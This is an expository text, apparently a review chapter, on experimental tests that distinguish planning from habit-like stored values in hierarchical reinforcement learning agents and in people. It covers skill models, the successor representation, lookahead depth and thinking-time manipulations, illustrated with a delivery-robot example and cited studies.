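Switching after failures is much weaker evidence of planning than it seems. In Sutton and colleagues' simple rule for learning a skill model, the agent runs the skill to its end, then shifts the predicted chances a little towards what happened. With α at 0.1, one stranded trip lowers the predicted chance of reaching room A from 0.9 to 0.81 and of reaching room B from 0.1 to 0.09, and raises the chance of getting stuck from 0 to 0.1. The planner then computes 0.81 × 10 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.64. The reactive selector corrects its stored value directly and gets 9.6 + 0.1 × (0 − 9.6), which is also 8.64. The two figures remain equal after every later trip as long as the values of the rooms stay the same. Four failures in a row bring both figures down to 6.3, and both robots switch on the same trip. With an even mix of successes and failures, the average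 figure takes 12 trips to fall below 6.4.

A robot that keeps driving into the boxes may just be learning slowly. Sutton and colleagues mention that α can be set to 1 divided by the number of times the agent has run the skill, which makes the model a plain average of all past runs. A robot whose 100 past runs averaged 9.6 would need 51 failures in a row before it switched. An experimenter who saw only the first 20 failures might well call this a habit, even though the upper level compares predicted results before every trip.

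### Detours that start before the obstacle is visible

The lower level may find a detour by reacting rather than planning. A stored rule such as "if something is in the way, follow the wall to the left" will get a robot around many obstacles without any prediction.

A better test makes the robot choose before it can sense the obstacle. Suppose the route to room A forks near the hall and both branches reach the room, but the left one is shorter, so the robot normally takes it. The experimenter piles boxes in the left branch, beyond a bend, sets the robot down beside them, lets it try to pass and carries it back to the hall. On the next run, a lower level that plans can turn right at the fork, while one that only reacts turns left and deals with the boxes when it reaches them.

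The measure is the change in execution at the fork, computed only over runs of "go to A". This change has to be compared with that of a second group, because a robot that someone has just carried around and bumped into boxes may turn right only because it is behaving more erratically. The second group could meet the same boxes pushed against the wall, leaving room to pass. If these robots keep turning left and the first group turns right, the difference comes from what the robots learned about the route.

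An agent that detours late may still be able to plan its route, even if it didn't do so this time. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (2024) suggests that people might learn to leave out the lower-level planner when using it takes a lot of effort and one fixed action works reliably throughout a part of the task. A corridor that has been clear for months is one such part. The tester can check later runs to see whether the robot starts turning at the fork after one bad trip or only after many.

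### Dropping a skill midway

Instead of finding another way to room A, the robot may turn round in the corridor and head for room B. Agents that interrupt their skills can do this. Under the rule that Sutton and colleagues analyse, the agent drops its current skill o as soon as a fresh choice is worth more than continuing:

Q(s,o) < V(s)

Sutton and colleagues prove that, with a fixed set of skills and accurate values, interrupting in this way never makes the agent worse off from any state. It makes the agent strictly better off from any state where the agent has some chance of reaching a point where the rule applies.

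They illustrate the benefit of interrupting skills with an agent that crosses an open space using seven skills, each of which heads straight for a landmark. Running every skill to its end takes 600 steps because the agent visits each landmark on the way. If it can switch skills earlier, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, close to the 425 of the best possible path. In another example, a sliding mass has to get from position 0 to position 2, but the only skill available at the start brings it to rest at position 1. The trip takes more than 200 steps if the agent finishes that skill before starting the next. It takes 121 if the agent interrupts the first skill, because the mass doesn't stop at position 1.

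Neither result requires the agent to predict anything while it moves. The values in the rule may come from planning or learning, and once the agent has them, it can check the rule by looking them up. Suppose the robot has been stranded at the boxes several times, and its stored value for continuing "go to A" from there has dropped to 3, while its stored value for "go to B" from the same spot is 6. A reactive selector that checks at every step turns the robot round at the boxes. On the next trip, the robot may well set off for room A again and turn round in the same place, because its stored value for "go to A" from the hall has fallen much less. A planner that knew about the boxes would have chosen room B while the robot was still in the hall.

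Stopping midway therefore shows that the upper level can make a new choice while a skill is running. To show that the upper level plans, the robot would have to turn round on its first run after learning about the boxes, at a point where it can't sense them and has no history of failing. Even then, the tester has to confirm that the robot gave up on room A, since it could have turned round to take a detour.

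How often the agent checks whether to interrupt a skill also matters. Klissarov and colleagues describe a setting, k, for the number of steps between checks. At k = 1 the agent checks after every action, and when k equals the full length of the skill, it never interrupts. An agent with k = 20 may continue well past the point where stopping became sensible, and a tester could mistake this for habit.

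If an agent that learns its own skills constantly checks whether to continue the current one, its skills can end up lasting only one step each. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) analyses a rule that continues a skill only if its value is higher than that of a fresh choice. If the agent picks skills by the same values, a fresh choice always selects the most valuable skill available, so the current skill's value is never higher and the rule ends it at every step. The agent may pick the same skill again each time, which would look to an observer like one uninterrupted run.

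Liu and Jing also tested option-critic, a well-known method that uses reward to learn skills and when to end them, in a world of four rooms. With eight skills instead of one, the average number of steps to the goal fell from 962.5 to 117.4. When they forced the agent to choose a new skill after every action, the average fell almost as much, from 963.2 to 122.5. The extra skills helped even when none lasted longer than one step. A tester who finds eight skills in a program can't assume that they divide its behaviour into eight kinds of multi-step sequence, and has to check how long each one runs.

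Some agents instead stop when they detect that a skill has failed. In *Robust Hierarchical Planning with Policy Delegation* (Lai, 2020), each skill has a known intended effect, such as "the robot is in room A". After an attempt, the agent compares the intended effect with the state it observes to determine whether the attempt worked. From these comparisons, it can learn the conditions under which an action succeeds, for example that driving down the corridor requires the corridor to be clear.

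A mismatch is a good trigger for planning, but the agent may still respond to it with a stored routine, such as trying again three times. The agent's next actions are more informative. An agent in Lai's design makes a rough plan at the highest level and works out the details of each skill only when it needs them, using the latest state information. After a disturbance, it can keep the rough plan and rework the current part. Its detours may therefore begin late even though it plans them, which is another reason not to treat a late detour as proof that an agent is only reacting.

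### Stored predictions of later visits

The successor representation, a stored prediction of which states the agent will visit later, falls between looking up a value and predicting what a skill will lead to. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who usually drives home from work but sometimes takes the subway to a bar. Their stored entry for the workplace would contain the expected visits to the car, the subway, home and the bar, but not the order in which one leads to another.

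Applied to skills, the formula is

M(s,o,x) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = x) ]

The agent starts skill o in state s at time 0 and afterwards chooses skills in its usual way. The term 1(sₜ = x) equals 1 if the agent is in state x at time t, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all times t, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. M(s,o,x) is therefore the expected number of visits to x, with later visits counting for less. The value of the skill is then

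Q(s,o) = Σ M(s,o,x) R(x)

where the sum covers all states x and R(x) is the current reward in each. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the successor representation as a compilation of the single transitions, which it discards once it has added them up. A skill model is also a compilation, but it stops at the end of the skill. M carries on through all the skills that usually follow.

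The delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the state "holding parcel X" and 6 for "holding parcel Y". After long experience, its M contains 0.9 visits to "holding X" and 0.1 visits to "holding Y" after "go to A", and the reverse after "go to B". If parcel X becomes worthless, the robot multiplies the same predictions by the new rewards, gets the same values of 0.6 and 5.4 as the full planner did after devaluation, and switches to "go to B" on its first trip. An agent can therefore pass a devaluation test without working through the consequences of its choice one skill at a time.

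Swapping the parcels separates the two. The experimenter puts parcel Y in room A and parcel X in room B, places the robot in each room in turn and lets it run "collect", but never lets it start from the hall. A planner that simulates both the drive and the collecting now gets

Q(hall, go to A) = 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4

Q(hall, go to B) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6

and sets off for room B. The robot with stored visit predictions has learned that collecting in room A leads to "holding Y", but its entries for the hall still predict that "go to A" mostly leads to "holding X". It computes 9.6 and 6.4 as before and sets off for room A.

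The entries for the hall are out of date because the robot updates a state's predictions only when it leaves that state. It adjusts them towards what it has just seen plus the predictions stored for the next state. Collecting in room A corrects the entries for room A, but the correction can't reach the hall until the robot drives from the hall again. Russek and colleagues found the same failure in their maze. After learning about the barrier from right beside it, the simulated agent still walked straight up to it on its next run from the start, and no setting of the learning rates or other parameters made it take the detour.

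The result of the swap also depends on how the agent divides the world into states. If the robot attaches the reward to "collecting in room A" instead of to the parcel, the swap changes only rewards, and M stays correct. The robot lowers the reward for collecting in room A to 6, raises the one for room B to 10, and switches to room B. The robot's builder can look up which states it uses. With an animal or a person, the experimenter has to make the new link obvious, for example by giving each parcel a distinctive look that the subject already associates with its worth.

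An agent may also correct its predictions before the test. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates memory processes that help people combine separate experiences during pauses, much like the simulations a Dyna agent runs when idle. While standing still, a robot could replay an old drive from the hall to room A, followed by its recent collection of parcel Y, and correct its predictions for the hall. It would then choose room B at the test just by looking up its predictions. Testing immediately after the change leaves less time for replay. The experimenter can also vary the length of the pause, because an agent that plans at the moment of choice should do about equally well without a pause.

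Stored visit predictions also handle badly one kind of change that affects only rewards. Suppose room B also has a cupboard, which the robot has learned to ignore because it was always empty. The experimenter puts a new parcel worth 20 in the cupboard, then starts the robot inside room B and lets it find the parcel. A planner computes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 for "go to B" and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 for "go to A". The stored predictions contain almost no visits to the cupboard, so the new reward hardly affects the robot's choice and it still heads for room A. Researchers call this policy revaluation, because the agent has to change its policy in room B to see that its first choice should change as well.

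### Reward changes and transition changes in people

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions in two experiments. In the first, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two chains of three pictures, with one chain ending in a larger reward, and rated which starting picture they preferred. Next they saw only the middle and final pictures. In some games the two final rewards had swapped places, and in others each middle picture now led to the other chain's final picture. Either change made the other starting picture the better one. Participants then gave a second rating without having seen the starting pictures in sequence again.

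Participants' ratings shifted after both changes, but more after the reward change than after the transition change (p < 0.01). In control games, where nothing had changed, the ratings stayed about the same, so forgetting doesn't explain the shifts. An agent with only stored values would not have adjusted to either change, one with only a successor representation would have adjusted only to the reward change, and a full planner would have adjusted equally well to both. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored visit predictions with some planning, or with replay that has a similar effect. People also took longer to respond after a transition change, which is consistent with extra computation at that point.

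People may learn about new links more slowly than about new rewards, but that can't explain their trouble with policy revaluation, in which only a reward changed. Momennejad and colleagues added this condition in the second experiment, where 88 participants steered a figure through the rooms of a castle. The odds that a participant switched to the better first choice were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary reward change as after a transition change, and about 1.9 times as high as after the policy revaluation. Results for the transition change and the policy revaluation did not differ reliably.

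In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, Kahn and Daw (2025) wanted to follow people's strategies over many choices instead of relying on a single test. In their task, 100 participants chose one of two islands and then one of the two boats there, each with its own chance of holding treasure. Between rounds of these choices, a random boat came to the participant's home island and showed whether it held treasure. This visit could not change a stored value for an island, because the participant had not chosen one. Any effect on the next choice of island therefore had to come from knowing which boats belong to which island.

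A planner values an island by its better boat. An agent with stored visit predictions values it by the average of its boats, weighted by how often the agent has recently picked each one. The two methods can disagree after the chances change. Suppose an agent always takes the boat with an 85% chance on island A and the one with a 67.5% chance on island B. The chances for these two boats then fall to 32.5% and 15%, while the neglected boats now have chances of 67.5% on island A and 85% on island B. A planner that has learned the new chances goes to island B for the 85% boat. An agent that still uses the old visit predictions compares 32.5% with 15% and goes to island A.

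Kahn and Daw found signs of both methods. They estimated the weight people gave to stored visit predictions, relative to planning, at 0.60 after changes that left the better boat on each island the same and 0.34 after changes like the one above. They estimated a shift in this direction for 93 of the 100 participants, but their statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group average, so those 93 are not independent confirmations. The boats never moved between islands, so the experiment involved changes in people's own later choices rather than transition changes in the strict sense. The results suggest that a person can plan more after their stored predictions have proved wrong, so someone tested only once may be relying mainly on either method.

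Musial and colleagues extended the castle task to test whether heavy drinkers rely more on stored predictions. They recruited 520 people, half with high-risk drinking, and had them look for cash in a virtual apartment or for their favourite drinks in a virtual bar. Each environment had four paths through ten places. After learning the best path, participants had nine practice trials that started partway along, where they could discover a change. They then had five test trials from the beginning, without feedback.

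In the apartment experiment, low-risk drinkers adapted well when a reward grew and when one appeared in an empty place they had often passed. After a transition change, they switched paths no more often than people did by mistake in the control condition. But they adapted to policy revaluation about as well as to the ordinary reward changes. This result contradicts the earlier castle experiment and doesn't fit the usual successor representation.

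Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People may plan but learn new links more slowly than new rewards, which the earlier result seemed to exclude. Or they may store visit predictions that treat all paths as equally likely, perhaps because the task made them try each path once at the start, so a place they later avoided would still count. Musial and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because it fitted the choices slightly better and partly because people responded about 50 milliseconds faster after transition changes than after reward changes, whereas a planner should have had more to compute after transition changes. The timing in the picture experiment was the reverse. People who had not learned the new links, and so saw nothing to reconsider, would also be expected to respond quickly.

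High-risk and low-risk drinkers did not differ in how much better they adapted to reward changes than to transition changes, but the setting did affect this gap. In the apartment, the odds of adapting were about 73 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, compared with about 9 times as high in the bar. Musial and colleagues take this as a sign that both groups relied more on plain stored values in the bar. Lower attention or motivation in the bar is an unlikely explanation, because they found no difference between the settings in how well people had learned the best path.

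Musial and colleagues suggest deciding between their two explanations by giving people more practice with the new links. A planner that learns links slowly should improve, while someone with stored visit predictions should not. Extra practice has a side effect in an agent with skills, because each time the delivery robot collects a parcel after the swap, it also corrects its stored value for the room. At α = 0.1, seven collections in each room lower the stored value of room A to 7.9 and raise that of room B to 8.1. A robot that simulates only the drive and then looks up the room's value will now choose room B, as does a robot that also simulates the collecting.

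## How many skills ahead an agent looks

A planner has to stop looking ahead at some point, because the possible futures multiply with each choice. An agent that chooses among eight skills at every point faces 8 sequences of one skill, 64 of two and 512 of three, even if each skill can end in only one place. One way to stop is to simulate a few choices and use a stored value for everything after them. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) calls this "plan-until-habit".

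For an upper level that chooses among skills, the depth-limited value takes two lines:

Q₀(s,o) = the stored value of starting skill o in state s

Qₖ(s,o) = R(s,o) + Σ P(s'|s,o) max Qₖ₋₁(s',o')

R and P come from the skill model, as in the planning equation, and the maximum runs over the skills o' available in s'. The number k is the lookahead depth. Applying the second line k times adds up the predicted rewards of k successive skills, and the first line then adds the stored value of the state they reach. At k = 0 the agent simulates nothing and is a reactive selector. When k is at least the number of skills left in the task, the agent no longer uses stored values and is a full planner.

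With discounting, a small k is often enough. Suppose γ is 0.9, every skill lasts ten steps, the skill models are correct and no stored value is wrong by more than 1. Each simulated skill multiplies the maximum error by 0.9¹⁰, so the computed values are wrong by at most about 0.35 at k = 1 and 0.12 at k = 2.

The delivery robot has no discounting, and it needs k = 2 to respond when parcel X loses its worth. At the loading dock, away from both rooms, it learned that holding parcel X is now worth 0. It has not collected anything in room A since then, so its stored value for room A is still 10. With k = 1 it computes

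Q₁(hall, go to A) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6

and sets off for room A as before. With k = 2 it also simulates "collect" and finds that room A leads to a worthless parcel. It then gets the full planner's values, 0.6 for "go to A" and 5.4 for "go to B", and switches.

The one-skill planner predicts where each drive would end and compares the results before choosing, but it fails a standard revaluation test with the same score as a reactive selector. Failing that test therefore shows only that the robot looks fewer than two skills ahead.

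### Moving the change closer

To estimate lookahead depth, an experimenter can bring a change closer to the first choice one skill at a time and see when that choice begins to respond. Testing for three skills takes a longer chain. Suppose the robot now has to run "hand in" after collecting, which turns parcel X into a blue token worth 10 and parcel Y into a green token worth 6. The blue token then loses its worth, and the experimenter controls how far back towards the hall the robot's stored values reflect this:

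1. Three skills away: the robot receives some blue tokens at the dock and gets nothing for them, until its stored value for holding one is 0.
2. Two skills away: the experimenter also sets the robot down at the desk with parcel X and lets it run "hand in" until its stored value for holding parcel X is close to 0.
3. One skill away: the experimenter also sets it down in room A and lets it run "collect" until its stored value for room A is close to 0.

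The robot never practises from the hall. After each stage the experimenter lets it choose there once and stops it as soon as it sets off, so that the trip itself teaches it nothing. The predicted first choices are:

| Lookahead depth | Change three skills away | Change two skills away | Change one skill away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | room A | room A | room A |
| 1 | room A | room A | room B |
| 2 | room A | room B | room B |
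| 3 | room B | room B | room B |

The estimate is the greatest distance at which the agent's first choice changes. Each stage has to include the earlier ones because a two-skill planner never uses its stored value for room A. If the experimenter corrected only that value, a one-skill planner would change its first choice, but a two-skill planner would not.

Above all, the stored values between the change and the hall must still be the old ones. Suppose parcel X is worthless in the original task and α is 0.1. A one-skill planner that replays "collect" in room A while it waits at the dock cuts its stored value for the room by a tenth each time. After five replays the value is 5.9, just below the 6 for room B, and the robot switches as if it looked two skills ahead. People may do something similar. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues,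 2026) reviews evidence that people simulate outcomes when they receive a reward and while they rest between trials, as well as when they choose. It also describes a proposal in which the planner's own computations update its stored values. In such an agent, a deep search could change the stored values so that later shallow searches look deeper than they are.

The opposite mistake is stopping the practice too early. After four runs of "collect" in the final stage, the stored value of room A is about 6.6, so a one-skill planner still prefers room A and looks like a reactive selector.

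A robot with a successor representation would respond at all three distances. To rule out this possibility, the experimenter must also change a transition, such as by swapping which parcel earns which token and letting the robot discover the swap at the desk.

A change also has less effect the further away it is. With γ at 0.9 and skills of five steps each, a loss of 10 lowers the value of the first choice by 5.9 if it is one skill away, but by only 2.1 if it is three away. An agent that chooses with some randomness will therefore respond less to the distant change, even if it plans that far ahead. A fair test compares its response with that of a full planner with the same randomness at the same distance.

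An agent's search depth can also vary. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* models a planner that extends its search where further thought is most likely to help and uses stored values for the branches it leaves out. A robot that looks two skills ahead on half its trips would switch on about half of them. The share of switches at each distance describes such an agent better than a single number.

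A tester may not be able to control which stored values are out of date in a large neural network, but can instead lengthen the problem until the agent fails. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested language models this way, requiring them to find a path through a graph in a single pass of the network, without writing out any reasoning. A small network trained from scratch could look ahead up to three steps, larger models with extra training four or five, and GPT-5.4 seven. These steps are moves in a graph, not skills. Success on a familiar kind of problem is also weaker evidence of lookahead than a response to a change the agent has never acted on.

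### Counting in skills

If the drive to room A takes 30 actions, a planner that looks one skill ahead predicts the state 30 actions later in a single step, without simulating anything on the way. A lower level that simulates all 30 actions looks just as many actions ahead, but no further than the end of the current skill. The number of actions an agent looks ahead is therefore a poor measure of how many choices the upper level considers.

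*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a planning program for games, shows how much the two counts can differ. It builds on MuZero, a program that learns a model of its task and searches with it before each move. OptionZero also learns which runs of actions to treat as one move. These units are fixed action sequences, so they are simpler than skills, but the program predicts each unit's end state and total reward in a single step, much as a skill model does. In a grid world where the shortest route takes 30 actions, the trained program covered it in four units.

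Huang and colleagues also measured search depth in 26 Atari video games. Counted in single actions, the average depth was 14.5 without multi-action units and 24.9 with units of up to six actions. One choice could now cover six actions, so the program may not have considered more choices in a row. In *Hero*, average depth fell from 22.3 to 12.2 while the score rose from about 13,600 to 19,900, so searching more actions ahead does not reliably mean better play.

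Kuperwajs and colleagues place these methods on a scale from fine to coarse. Simulating one transition at a time is at the fine end. The successor representation, which covers the whole future in one step, is at the coarse end, and planning with skills lies between the two.

An experimenter can test whether an agent's lookahead is limited by skills or by actions by varying the number of actions while keeping the number of skills fixed. Suppose the corridor to each room grows from 30 actions to 90, and the robot practises the longer drives until its skill models are accurate again. A planner that looks two skills ahead should respond to the loss of parcel X as before. An upper level that plans in single actions, and can look only 40 ahead, will get only partway down the corridor and stop responding to the loss.

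The count also depends on where skills begin and end. If practice has merged driving and collecting into one skill, parcel X is only one skill away from the hall. A planner that looks one skill ahead will pass the test, provided its model predicts the parcel instead of a stored reward. An estimate of depth therefore needs evidence about skill boundaries.

### Three stages and two time limits

Keramati and colleagues estimated lookahead depth in 30 people with a task that allowed values of k from 0 to 2. On each trial, a participant chose between two abstract pictures. Each picture led to one of two second-stage states with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. There the participant chose between two more pictures, each again with a common and a rare result, and arrived at one of four final states. Only one final state held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials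 and then moved to another at random.

After a rewarded trial, each depth predicts a different pattern of first choices on the next trial:

| Transitions on the rewarded trial | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| common, then common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| common, then rare | repeat | repeat | switch |
| rare, then common | repeat | switch | switch |
| rare, then rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

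An agent with k = 0 repeats whatever choice came before the reward. With k = 1, it aims for the second-stage state it passed through, because the stored value there has just risen, and ignores whether the second transition was common or rare. With k = 2, it aims for the final state that gave the reward. After a rare second transition, that final state is easier to reach from the other second-stage state, so if both transitions were rare, the agent repeats its first choice.

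Keramati and colleagues turned these patterns into two scores. In the formulas below, C stands for a common transition, R for a rare one, and P for the probability of repeating the first choice:

score for k = 2: P(CC) + P(RR) − P(CR) − P(RC)

score for k = 1: P(CC) + P(CR) − P(RC) − P(RR)

An agent that always followed the k = 2 column would score 2 and 0. One that followed the k = 1 column would score 0 and 2, and a purely reactive agent would score 0 on both.

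Fifteen participants had 2 seconds for each choice, and the other fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups showed the k = 2 pattern, but it was stronger in the group with more time, after rewarded trials (p = 0.011) and unrewarded ones (p = 0.027). The k = 1 pattern was stronger in the hurried group after rewarded trials (p = 0.034), with no difference after unrewarded ones (p = 0.9). When Keramati and colleagues fitted mixtures of the three strategies to the first choices, the best model for each group combined k = 1 and k = 2 and left out k = 0. The weight on k = 1 was higher for the hurried group (p < 0.01).

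The stored values matter to this result. An agent that looked one step ahead without using them would find no reward, since only the final states give reward, and would be indifferent between the two first pictures. The participants did not show this indifference.

The evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure is fairly good, but the groups were small, and the hurried group had more practice (500 trials, compared with 350 for the unhurried group). Every trial also began with the same two pictures, so participants could have planned their next first choice as soon as they saw the reward, before the time limit applied. Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe a dispute over the two-stage task on which this one is based. Some researchers argue that sophisticated learning without a model can produce choices that look planned, and others that planning with a mistaken idea of the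 task can look like habit. Adding a third stage does not rule out either possibility.

Each choice in the task was a single key press, so the experiment measured depth in actions. The depth-limited formula also applies to skills, and so does the logic of the two scores, if each transition becomes a skill with a common and a rare ending. The robot's drives, which end in the wrong room one time in ten, already have this form. The effect of time pressure may not apply to skills. A hurried person might look fewer skills ahead, which would reduce the upper level's lookahead depth, or might look the same number ahead but stop imagining the details inside each skill, which would leave that depth unchanged.

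### Reusing remembered routes

People can also plan further ahead by remembering parts of earlier plans. Huys, Lally and colleagues studied this in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015). *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, a commentary by Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), explains the task. Participants moved among six states and planned three to five moves at a time. Most moves brought a small gain or loss, but three lost 70 points and one earned 140.

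Participants broke the problem into shorter stretches, mostly ones that ended with the 140-point move. They also came to reuse particular stretches instead of working them out again, and which ones they reused depended on their early experience. In *Habits of Mind*, Éltető and Dayan propose that a planner can use such stretches to jump several steps at once. This reduces the depth of planning, so five moves made of two remembered stretches require only two choices.

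Huys and colleagues call the remembered sequences new "options", the technical term for skills. These may be closer to fixed action sequences, and *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* also distinguishes the two. The finding supports the idea that people plan in units longer than one action, but it does not show that they have models of skills that can adjust during execution.

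The results also suggest that a tester can underestimate depth by placing the change behind a heavy loss, because participants tended to stop looking along any path that included one. From one starting state, the best five-move route earned 70 points and used the 140-point move twice, but it began with a large loss. Most participants took a route worth 60 instead. A tester who placed the change behind that loss would have concluded that these people looked only one move ahead, although they planned further on other paths.

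Unlikely outcomes have a similar effect. In a three-step game about steering a spaceship, *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* found that people ignored low-probability branches and also limited how far ahead they planned, and that older adults planned less deeply than young ones. The change should therefore lie on a likely path with no large loss before it. People remember different stretches, so the tester also has to work out the boundaries for each participant.

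### Giving the agent more time

A second way to measure planning is to vary how long the agent can think or how many possibilities it can examine before it acts. An agent that plans at the moment of choice should do better with more time, especially on problems that require looking further ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this pattern in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network needed more extra thinking steps for longer corridors. A reactive selector should gain nothing from extra time once it has looked up its stored values.

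A clear gain from extra thinking is good evidence that the agent computes something useful when it chooses. The absence of a gain is much harder to interpret, as early experiments on MuZero showed. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) varied MuZero's search on eight tasks, including Sokoban and Go on a small board. Agents limited to searching two actions ahead during training still got reasonable results, even in those two games. Trained agents that searched before acting scored only 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that did not search. Raising the budget to 625 simulations per move left the median score 4.7 points below the usual one.

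MuZero certainly searches, so its small response is weak evidence about whether it plans. During training, its policy learns to match the results of its searches, and by the end the policy alone chooses actions nearly as well as search does in many tasks. Hamrick and colleagues found a strong benefit from searching at test time only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. They suspect that errors in the learned model caused the decline at large search budgets.

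Newer planners can also do nearly as well with a smaller budget. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that control simulated objects by predicting the results of thousands of candidate action sequences. It cut the number of candidates by 70% on average across 16 combinations of planner and task, and success fell by more than 2 percentage points in only two of them. On Push-T, a task about pushing a block, one planner succeeded in 96% of development tests with either 9,000 or 2,400 candidates, though it took different routes. The paper's procedure approved reduced budgets ranging from 3.3% to 80% of the original, so a cut that does no harm in one task may be too deep for another.

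The range of budgets matters too. On the same task but with different planners, *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that a wider search raised the success of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. At the small budget, replanning during the task raised success to 36.1%. Frequent replanning can therefore hide a weak search, so a tester interested in depth should score the first plan or the first choice.

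Extra search also doesn't help if the model it relies on is wrong. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when language models searched deeper in a text version of a game about crossing a frozen lake, they used far more computation but their returns stayed negative. The agent in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) learned to search more in states where a mistake would be serious and more search was likely to change its decision. Testing such an agent only on easy choices would therefore show little use of extra search.

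A gain from extra computation does not show that the agent looks further ahead, either. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row and reconstructed the move sequences the models considered in their written reasoning. One model won more games when it was given a larger reasoning budget. But across the 14 models whose full reasoning the researchers could read, considering more candidate moves predicted winning, while looking further ahead did not predict it after they controlled for the number of candidates.

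Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper lookahead affected the choice. They deleted parts of three models' reasoning and let each model choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move, along with the final conclusion, changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5% of turns. Restoring the deeper passages as well lowered that figure by at most 2.1 percentage points. These models simulated several moves ahead but mostly chose on the basis of one, so the depth an agent simulates can exceed the depth it uses. An evaluator can measure the depth it uses by changing a distant outcome and checking whether the agent's first choice changes.

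A fixed shallow search produces a flat response for a simpler reason. With k fixed at 1, the delivery robot predicts two possible endings for each of its two drives, compares the totals and stops, so ten more seconds make no difference. Giving it too little time to finish would disrupt its choice, but it would also disrupt a slow lookup, so the disruption wouldn't distinguish the two.

Extra time may not help even a robot that searches deeper whenever it can. Until something changes, its stored values are correct, so it gets 9.6 and 6.4 at every depth. A tester should therefore vary thinking time after a change that has made some stored values wrong. Suppose parcel X has become worthless and the robot has learned this only at the dock. If it looks one skill ahead when hurried and two when it has time, it will go to room A on hurried trips and room B on the others. A robot with k fixed at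 2 will choose room B whenever it has time to finish. Robots with k fixed at 0 and at 1 will both go to room A however long they have, so the tester needs a change only one skill away to tell them apart.

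## Telling a shallow planner from a reactive selector

The delivery robot needs a stored value for each room, whichever kind of upper level it has, so a planner that looks one skill ahead and a reactive selector can have the same room values. But to value a drive from the hall, the planner computes R + Σ P V, using the stored V for each room, while the reactive selector looks up a single number, q.

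In a stable world, practice also brings q to R + Σ P V. The average gap between the two shrinks by a fraction α with each drive, so if α is 0.1 and q starts at 0, the gap for "go to A" falls from 9.6 to about 3.3 after ten drives and 0.05 after fifty.

To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter has to change R, P or V and record a choice before q is updated. V is the best one to change because the robot can learn what a room is worth while it is in the room. R and P describe the drive itself, so a robot with a simple learning rule learns them by driving, and each drive also corrects q. If the room values change by ΔV, the planner's estimate changes at once by Σ P ΔV, while q stays the same until the next drive.

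### The decisive test

The experimenter switches the robot on inside room A and lets it collect parcel X there, without reward, until its stored value for the room is close to 0. The experimenter then carries the robot to the hall and records the first skill it chooses. The one-skill planner now values "go to A" at 0.6 and "go to B" at 5.4, so it sets off for room B. The selector still values them at 9.6 and 6.4, so it sets off for room A, even though its stored value for the room is also close to 0.

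Russek and colleagues point out that planning and choosing from stored values differ in kind in these tests, not just in learning speed. Even a selector that learned very fast would choose wrongly on its first trip.

A robot that chooses with some randomness may go to room B by chance. Under the choice rule from the devaluation example, the planner goes to room B 92% of the time after the change and the selector 17% of the time, so one trip to room B is about 5.5 times as likely with the planner as with the selector. Two such trips are about 30 times as likely, if each follows a fresh round of training with new rooms and parcels.

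A neural network can also pass by accident. It uses the same connections for many situations, so learning in room A may lower its value for "go to A" in the hall just because both situations include a sign with the letter A. A program that keeps its values in a table can avoid this by changing only the entry for room A. With a network, the experimenter can guard against it by making the entrance to each corridor resemble the other room. Any accidental effect of learning in room A would then mostly lower the value of "go to B", whereas a prediction of where the drives lead would still lower the value of "go to A".

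### Habits that ignore value

The selector's stored values come from reward, but habits may not. In a chapter on habits, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point to an older view in which people form habits by repeating actions, whether or not the actions brought anything good. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* makes a similar objection to treating stored values as a model of habit, using the example of a dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys an order. The dog's learning depends entirely on how much it likes the treat, while a habit in the strict sense shouldn't depend on the outcome at all.

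A simple rule for such a habit keeps a strength h for each skill and corrects it after every choice:

new h = old h + α (c − old h)

Here c is 1 if the robot has just chosen that skill and 0 if it has chosen another. The rule does not use reward. A robot that follows its strongest habit goes to room A in the decisive test, as the reactive selector does.

The selector and the robot with the value-free habit behave differently if the experimenter lets the trips continue. The selector's stored value for "go to A" drops below 6.4 after about five trips, and the selector switches to room B. The other robot's habit grows stronger with every trip, so it never switches. Training can also make the two differ from the start. Suppose the experimenter makes only one skill available at a time and has the robot drive to room B 450 times and to room A 50 times, in mixed order. The selector learns values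 of about 6.4 for room B and 9.6 for room A, so it prefers room A when it can choose, while the habit favours room B.

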